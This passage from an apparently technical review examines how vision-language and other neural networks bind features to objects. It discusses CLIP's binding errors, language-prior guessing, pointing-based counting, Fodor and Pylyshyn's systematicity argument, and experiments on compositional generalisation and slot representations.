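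CLIP's binding errors plausibly come from a skew in its training data. CLIP is trained to pick out the right caption from a batch, and the other captions rarely describe the same objects with their attributes swapped. A list of the image's contents is usually enough to find the right caption, so training does little to push the two encoders to represent the pairing of objects and attributes in the same way. The large gains from training on swapped captions support this account. Reliance on typical combinations, such as yellow bananas, cannot be the main cause of errors in the search tests, because letters and spheres have no usual colour.

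Training data can explain why a model never learned to use the pairing of features with objects, while the way the model encodes them explains why it needed to learn this. Training on wrong answers that differ from the correct one in a single detail can teach something narrower than binding. Chodavarapu trained three vision-language models on such questions, and their accuracy on an independent test of spatial relations rose by 3, 6 and 23 percentage points. Most of the gain depended on seeing spatial questions in training, and little of it carried over to judging true and false statements.

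A model may answer a question about a photograph by guessing from language, relying on what is usually true instead of the image. Chodavarapu measured this by replacing each photograph with a plain grey image. The questions had three options, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

| Type of question | LLaVA-NeXT with the photograph | LLaVA-NeXT with a grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 79.0% | 40.0% |
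| Spatial relation | 42.6% | 33.8% |
| Which statement relates a whole and its part correctly | 79.8% | 78.2% |

The last type of question asks, for example, whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man. On 500 such questions, six models scored between 66% and 95% without seeing the photograph, and with one wording of the prompt all six did better without the photograph than with it. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence of binding. The colour questions do depend on the image, but a model that cannot see the image still beats chance on them.

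Guessing usually makes models look better at binding than they are, because ordinary scenes follow the usual pattern. Guessing cannot explain the failures in the search tests, where the target was equally likely to be present or absent. Binding errors also do not seem to explain why models describe objects that are not in a photograph. Across 200 images, Chodavarapu found almost no correlation (−0.05) between a model's accuracy on the questions about an image and LLaVA-1.5's tendency to report absent objects in it, though the measure was noisy.

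The image tokens may encode which features belong to which object even when the language model fails to use that information. Huang et al. and Michalkiewicz et al. found that probes recover more than 90% of it from the full set of tokens in some image models. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, does badly at conjunction search. Yet Koishigarina et al. found that a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors detected a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on this exact task, but its success shows that the encoder had not lost the information.

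*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) applies the same approach to counting. It trains one probe to predict the true number of objects from the image encoder's activity and another to predict the model's own answer, and uses a third to detect when the model is about to be wrong.

The best evidence that models fail to use information they already have comes from interventions that reduce errors without changing the objects. Chen and colleagues point out that models often recognise each shape correctly when asked about it individually, but then miscount the shapes. On plain images, GPT-5.4 mini referred to shapes vaguely in 84.5% of its answers, with phrases such as "on the left side", and in one example it counted the same ellipse twice. Printed numbers give each shape a unique label, much like the identifiers that language models learn for the items in a text. Filling in the shapes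 improved counting by only 1.7 points on average, and adding grid lines reduced it by 4.1, so extra visual detail does not explain the benefit of the numbers. Training models to point at objects one by one also removes many errors, without any change to the images.

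## Why binding matters for generalisation

Whether a network needs something like pointing to cope with scenes unlike its training data is a larger question than whether pointing removes errors. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. To handle a new combination of familiar features, a system has to reuse what it learned about those features in other combinations.
2. Reused features collide when several objects are present, unless the system records the grouping.
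3. Units for whole combinations avoid the collision, but they give up the reuse.
4. A system that generalises to new scenes with several objects therefore has to form the grouping on the spot.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the first three points about sentences in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The fourth is central to Greff and colleagues' 2020 survey.

### Reuse

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the approach that models the mind as a neural network. Their main evidence was that human abilities come in related groups, a pattern they call systematicity. For example, people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, because each entry is independent of the rest. The entries in a local code are independent in the same way. Fodor and Pylyshyn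 explain systematicity by proposing that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements.

They expected the same of animals. An animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square, would be very strange. They called this an empirical question and were "prepared to bet" on the answer, but they reported no experiment.

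The argument shows that reuse would explain systematic behaviour, but not that it is the only possible explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn say only that no other explanation seems to be available. A network trained on enough examples of both arrangements could also get both right.

A survey by Greff and colleagues collects cases in which networks failed to reuse what they knew. Image networks often learn features that transfer poorly to held-out combinations of attributes, and agents that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers shifted the paddle or added a wall. These cases are good evidence that networks fail to reuse knowledge, but weaker evidence that binding is the underlying cause, as the survey claims, since an agent that had memorised where the paddle usually sits would also fail.

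### Sentences collide too

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network that represents "John loves Mary" by three active features: John as the one who acts, loving, and Mary as the one acted upon. This works for one sentence. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the active features are

John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient

and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six. This is the four-unit example with clauses in place of objects. Each clause has three attributes (agent, verb and patient), so even if the features count how often they occur, the earlier formula gives (2!)² = 4 pairs of clauses that fit. Features that only mark presence fit more, such as "John hates Mary and Sally, and Bill loves Mary".

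"John-agent" already combines a person with a role. One fix is to use larger combinations, with one feature for John loving Mary and another for Bill hating Sally, but with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs this takes 100 million features, compared with 2,100 for separate agents, patients and verbs. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that even these features could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

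Repairing the problem with a separate feature for each combination also gives up reuse. A feature for John as agent has no more connection to a feature for John as patient than to one for having a handle. Nothing about such features would ensure that a network able to represent "John loves the girl" could also represent "the girl loves John". The same problem keeps the local code from applying its knowledge of positions to a new circle.

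The third step is too strong as a general statement, because a code doesn't have to consist entirely of combination units. O'Reilly and Busby's network mixed combination units with single-feature units and handled most familiar objects in new places, and the networks that Bowers and colleagues trained on varied lists of words learned reusable letter units. The trade-off between the additive and conjunctive parts of a code still holds within one set of units.

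### Learning from a crowded scene

Von der Malsburg also argues that binding speeds up learning. Suppose a network learns by strengthening the connections between all units that are active together. A scene with five objects, each with four features that no other object shares, activates 20 units. These form 190 pairs, but only 30 of the pairs join features of the same object. The other 160 join features that merely happen to appear in the same scene, yet the network strengthens those connections just as much. If it could single out one object at a time, it would strengthen only the 30 connections within objects.

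Accidental details differ from scene to scene, so they average out over many examples. On this account, binding affects how many examples a network needs, not whether it can learn at all. Von der Malsburg also points to associative memories, which store everything active at one moment as a single pattern. Because they don't store groups separately, they generalise badly to scenes that contain familiar groups in a new arrangement. By contrast, some models with a binding mechanism recognised a pattern after a single example.

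He wrote in 1995 that networks needed unrealistic numbers of examples once their input exceeded a few hundred units. Networks with far larger inputs now learn well, though usually from very large datasets. His argument applies most directly to learning rules that link any units that are active together. Modern training adjusts a connection only as far as the change reduces the network's error. This can keep the network from learning many accidental pairings, although examples are still needed to identify which ones are accidental.

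### Does the grouping have to form on the spot?

Greff and colleagues base the fourth step on how information moves through a network. In an ordinary network, the architecture and the weights largely determine which units influence which, and both are fixed once training ends. The network therefore can't combine features differently for each scene, as an unfamiliar scene may require.

Attention layers weaken this point, because they compute from each input how strongly one token influences another. The fourth step also overlooks that a convolutional grid, despite its fixed wiring, can represent a red triangle beside a blue square without having seen either combination, as long as it represents them at separate locations. Location doesn't help when the items are the people and actions in a sentence.

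A more defensible conclusion is that the network needs a way to keep objects apart even in combinations it hasn't encountered before. Slots and tags are designed to do this, and the binding identifiers that language models learn also do it. A large network that generalises well is therefore a counterexample only if it has no such mechanism.

### Generalising against handling many items

The first two steps together imply that a system tuned for generalisation will struggle with many items at once. In their 2021 preprint *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen used this idea to explain an observation the psychologist George Miller made in 1956. Miller noticed that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and show similar limits in unrelated tasks, such as matching a tone to one of several reference tones. He suspected the similarity was a coincidence, but the preprint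 attributes these limits to shared codes.

Their account has two kinds of parameter. Slow parameters, learned over years, represent recurring features such as colours and locations, which makes it possible to represent a display that nobody has seen before. Fast parameters record which features go together at the moment, for example that the yellow square is at the upper left. Because the fast parameters store several associations over the same units, the associations interfere with each other. The preprint models this storage with a Hopfield network, a memory that stores patterns in its connections and abruptly starts to lose them when there are more than a critical number.

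In a revised version, Frankland and colleagues call the effect the "curse of generalization". They illustrate it with a task in which people see several coloured squares and, after a delay, judge whether the square at one location has changed colour. Performance falls steeply beyond four or five squares. They write that a system can reduce the interference by learning combined codes for common items, which takes time and doesn't help with new ones, or by processing only a few items at once.

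In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) derived an exact law for the trade-off in a simplified model. The model stores two items and then receives a third, called the probe. In the similarity task, it has to choose the item nearer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is one of the two items, and the model has to choose it. The model treats two items as similar if they lie within a fixed distance of each other, and can't compare items that are farther apart. Let b be the share of all possible items that fall within this distance of a typical one.

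In the identification task, the other item is also within range with probability b. The model then has to guess between them, and otherwise it is right. In the similarity task, the model is right whenever exactly one item is within range, which has probability 2b(1 − b), and it guesses in all other cases. The probabilities of success are therefore

similarity: ½ + b − b²

identification: 1 − b/2

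When b is close to zero, identification is perfect and performance on the similarity task is at chance. As b rises to one half, similarity performance reaches its maximum of 75% and identification falls to 75%. Beyond that, both get worse. Only b appears in the formulas, so the same curve holds for colours, years or positions. If some regions of the space are more crowded than others, similarity performance falls below the curve.

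With n items, the probability of identifying the right one is

[1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb)

which approaches 1/(nb) when n is large, because about nb of the items are then within range and the model has to guess among them. The table gives values from the formulas for n items.

| Items | Identification, b = 0.5 | Identification, b = 0.1 | Similarity, b = 0.5 | Similarity, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
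| 2 | 75% | 95% | 75% | 59% |
| 5 | 39% | 82% | 47% | 49% |
| 10 | 20% | 65% | 23% | 54% |

The broad range is best for comparing two items but much worse for ten, even on the similarity task.

The identification formula also gives a rough estimate of how much shared features reduce accuracy. Suppose objects have one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and a model confuses any two objects that share a feature. Two random objects share a feature 19% of the time, so b is 0.19, and the model would identify the right object among ten only 46% of the time.

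Nurisso and colleagues then looked for the trade-off in trained networks. A small network with 50 inputs and ten hidden units, trained on the similarity task, improved on both measures until it reached the predicted boundary. It then moved along the boundary, getting better at identification and worse at similarity. They also trained an image network on bird photographs to recognise the species and to judge which of two species is more closely related to a third. The more weight they gave the second task, the worse the network did at the first. Their tests of language and vision-language models give weaker evidence for the trade-off. Three language models were tested on which of two people was born closer to a given year, and their accuracy fell as that year moved away from both birth years. This supports the assumption of a limited range, but it doesn't measure what the models lose in identification.

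The law depends on that limited range, because a model that could compare arbitrarily faint similarities exactly could do both tasks perfectly. The law also assumes, as Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge, that representations are not built from reusable parts. It therefore describes confusion between similar items but doesn't explain swapped features. More direct evidence for a trade-off with binding comes from codes with separate shape, position and conjunctive parts, such as those Johnston and colleagues measured in monkeys.

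### One object at a time

If shared codes interfere when a model handles many objects at once, handling the objects one at a time should help. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this in vision-language models. They started from the similarity pattern of Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens, which matches shared features (0.93) better than combination codes (0.63).

The gap is stronger evidence than it looks, because the two ideal patterns resemble each other. Among 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, an ideal shared code makes each object identical to itself, half similar to the six that share one feature with it, and unrelated to the other nine. An ideal combination code makes each object similar only to itself. These two patterns correlate at 0.63 if the comparison includes each object's similarity with itself, so a model with a purely shared code would score about 0.63 on the combination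 pattern, as Qwen2.5-VL did. LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 on the shared pattern against 0.56 on the combination pattern) and Gemma 3 (0.62 against 0.46) showed a weaker result in the same direction. All of these figures come from scenes with a single object, so they show that the models reuse features but not what happens when a scene contains many objects.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then studied Molmo, an open model trained to write the coordinates of each object before giving a count. The training did not specify where the model's attention should go, but in the middle layers, and most closely in layer 19, attention focused on each object as the model wrote its coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. A small group of attention heads in layer 19 was mainly responsible for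 this effect.

These interventions also showed that the model had some memory of what it had already counted. If the researchers substituted the attention pattern of a later object, the model skipped ahead to that object and continued from there. If they substituted the pattern of an earlier object, the model carried on with the rest of its sequence instead of starting again from that object.

The main experiment compared two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, one fine-tuned to answer directly and the other to list every object with its coordinates, shape and colour before answering. In the search task, each training scene had 50 letters, and the targets were six combinations of colour and shape, such as a green T. Test scenes used ten other combinations as targets, such as a green L, and contained between one and 50 copies of the target.

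Both versions were almost perfect with one target. Only the pointing version stayed accurate with more targets, although extra targets should make the task easier. The direct version had evidently learned a shortcut. It may have looked for a lone odd letter, a cue that disappears when 30 letters match the target, but the experiment doesn't identify the shortcut.

Some of the new target combinations had already appeared in training as distractors, because the distractors shared a colour or a shape with the target. One training example printed in the paper has a blue H as its target and several blue Fs as distractors, and the blue F is one of the test targets. Both versions handled a single new target, so the search results are better evidence about changes in the number of targets than about new combinations.

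In the counting task, the models trained on scenes with up to ten objects and were tested on scenes with 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well, including when the test scenes were more or less varied than the training scenes. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0%. On photographs, the pointing version again did better with larger counts, but both versions struggled even with counts within the training range.

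### Is it the pointing or the extra labels?

The direct version was trained only on the total number of objects in each scene, while the pointing version was also trained on each object's coordinates, shape and colour. The pointing version also numbers the objects as it lists them, so the total is the same as the last label it wrote. The direct version never had to give an answer above ten during training, and it would score 0% on larger scenes if it kept answering with numbers it had seen. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show that the model had no information about how many objects there were.

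Haputhanthri and colleagues tested several other formats, and the results rule out part of this explanation. A longer prompt did not fix the direct version. Having the model write a row of unlabelled dots before its answer also worked less well than pointing, so the extra steps alone are not enough. In another version, the model numbered every object and gave its shape and colour but wrote a dot in place of the coordinates. This still did worse than the full format.

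The most informative comparison is between two versions of the model trained on exactly the same labels. The best version gave each object's coordinates before describing it, while the other gave them afterwards and did worse. This result would be expected if the coordinates direct the model to a place before it reads off the features there. Explicit supervision probably explains some of the gap between pointing and answering directly, but it can't explain this difference.

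Coordinates are still labels, and every version that used them learned where the objects were from the training data. No version had to discover a useful sequence of locations by itself. Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that such supervised lists would be practical for a wide range of tasks, and they raise the possibility of training with rewards for correct answers, as developers do with reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.8's short answers in Wick's search tests showed that newer models don't always need the written list. Attention inside the network can apparently do some of what the list does before the model writes anything.

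### Does enough varied data remove the need?

The strongest objection to the argument is that large networks may learn to handle new combinations from data alone. Language and vision models have improved greatly, most of them without a designed binding mechanism such as slots or tags. Recent experiments test different steps of the argument, and their results conflict less than their titles suggest.

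Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the claim that handling new combinations requires reuse in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Each image showed a single object, and the network had to name two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape. They controlled how many values each attribute had and how many combinations containing each value appeared in training, then tested the network on the remaining combinations. To give the networks every advantage, they chose the version of each network that scored best on the test itself.

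Training on more values and more combinations improved generalisation, but training on more images of the same combinations did not. With little variety in the training data, the networks relied on misleading cues. With moderate variety, they represented the attributes in a way that didn't split into parts. With high variety, their code became additive, representing each combination as the sum of a colour part and a shape part. The paper proves that with such a code, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to generalise to all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means training on 20 of the 100 combinations.

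This partly supports the objection, because an ordinary network learned to reuse features without any special mechanism. But it could do so because its code is additive, and adding the codes of two objects loses which features belong to which object. As a network gets better at new single objects in this way, it depends more on something else to keep several objects apart. The experiment can't show whether varied data would also teach a network to do that, because no image contained two objects.

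Web-scale data doesn't guarantee the necessary variety. Uselis and colleagues point out that LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat". The pretrained models they tested, including CLIP and DINOv2, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

Two smaller contributions also concern reuse. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compared networks on a function of two numbers, testing them on inputs outside the training range. A network with a separate module for each input learned the two component functions and generalised. Fully connected networks, and networks with a narrow middle layer, did much worse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) treats training data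 and knowledge of a problem's structure as complementary, and identifies structure as the main bottleneck. It proposes designing the network around the right division into parts and learning the rest from varied data. Neither paper considers scenes with several objects.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, came closer to the fourth step. They generated scenes of three to six objects in three artificial worlds. Each object combined properties such as shape, size and material, and they held out 20% of the possible combinations for the test. The training sets covered progressively fewer of the remaining combinations but always contained 40,000 images. They then trained a small transformer to answer questions about the scenes, either from DINOv2's 256 patch tokens or from seven slots that a slot model had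 extracted from those tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about scenes made of new combinations, for transformers with two and five layers.

| World and variety in training | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, high | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, low | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
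| Super-CLEVR, high | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, low | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, high | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, low | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

In CLEVRTex, slots clearly outperform patch tokens when the answering network is small. When that network has five layers, patch tokens do better in all three worlds if the training data are varied, and the two are nearly equal if variety is low. Kapl and colleagues also found that slots needed fewer images, and that patch tokens caught up only with enough data, enough variety and a larger answering network. This roughly fits von der Malsburg's argument about learning speed. Explicit grouping reduces the examples and computation needed, but a network with plenty of both can do without it.

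The slots also had a small advantage unrelated to grouping, because Kapl and colleagues trained each slot model on images from the same artificial world, while DINOv2 had only its general training. However, seven slots contain far fewer numbers than 256 patch tokens. When a learned layer compressed the patch tokens to seven vectors, the five-layer network scored 78.9% in the easiest CLEVRTex condition, below the slots' 82.5%. Simple clustering of the patches into seven groups gave only 52.8%, so accuracy depends heavily on how a model forms its groups and what it stores about each.

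Probes by Huang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues showed that DINOv2's patch tokens already contain most of the grouping. Kapl and colleagues therefore compared grouping by a dedicated mechanism with grouping that a large network had acquired in general training. Their results are evidence against the need for a dedicated mechanism, but not against the weaker claim that a network needs some way to keep objects apart.

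One test replaced the images with a list of every object's true properties, which solves the binding problem completely. When the answering network was large enough, its accuracy on familiar combinations of properties was almost perfect regardless of the training set. On new combinations, accuracy was almost perfect in CLEVRTex when the training set was varied, but it dropped notably when the training set included few combinations. Knowing which features belong together is not enough to generalise. The answering network also has to learn to treat "red" and "cube" separately, and a narrow set of examples doesn't force it to.

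CLIP has the opposite weakness. Its vectors record the pairing, but largely in a form that is specific to each combination and carries over poorly to new ones, as the third step predicts.
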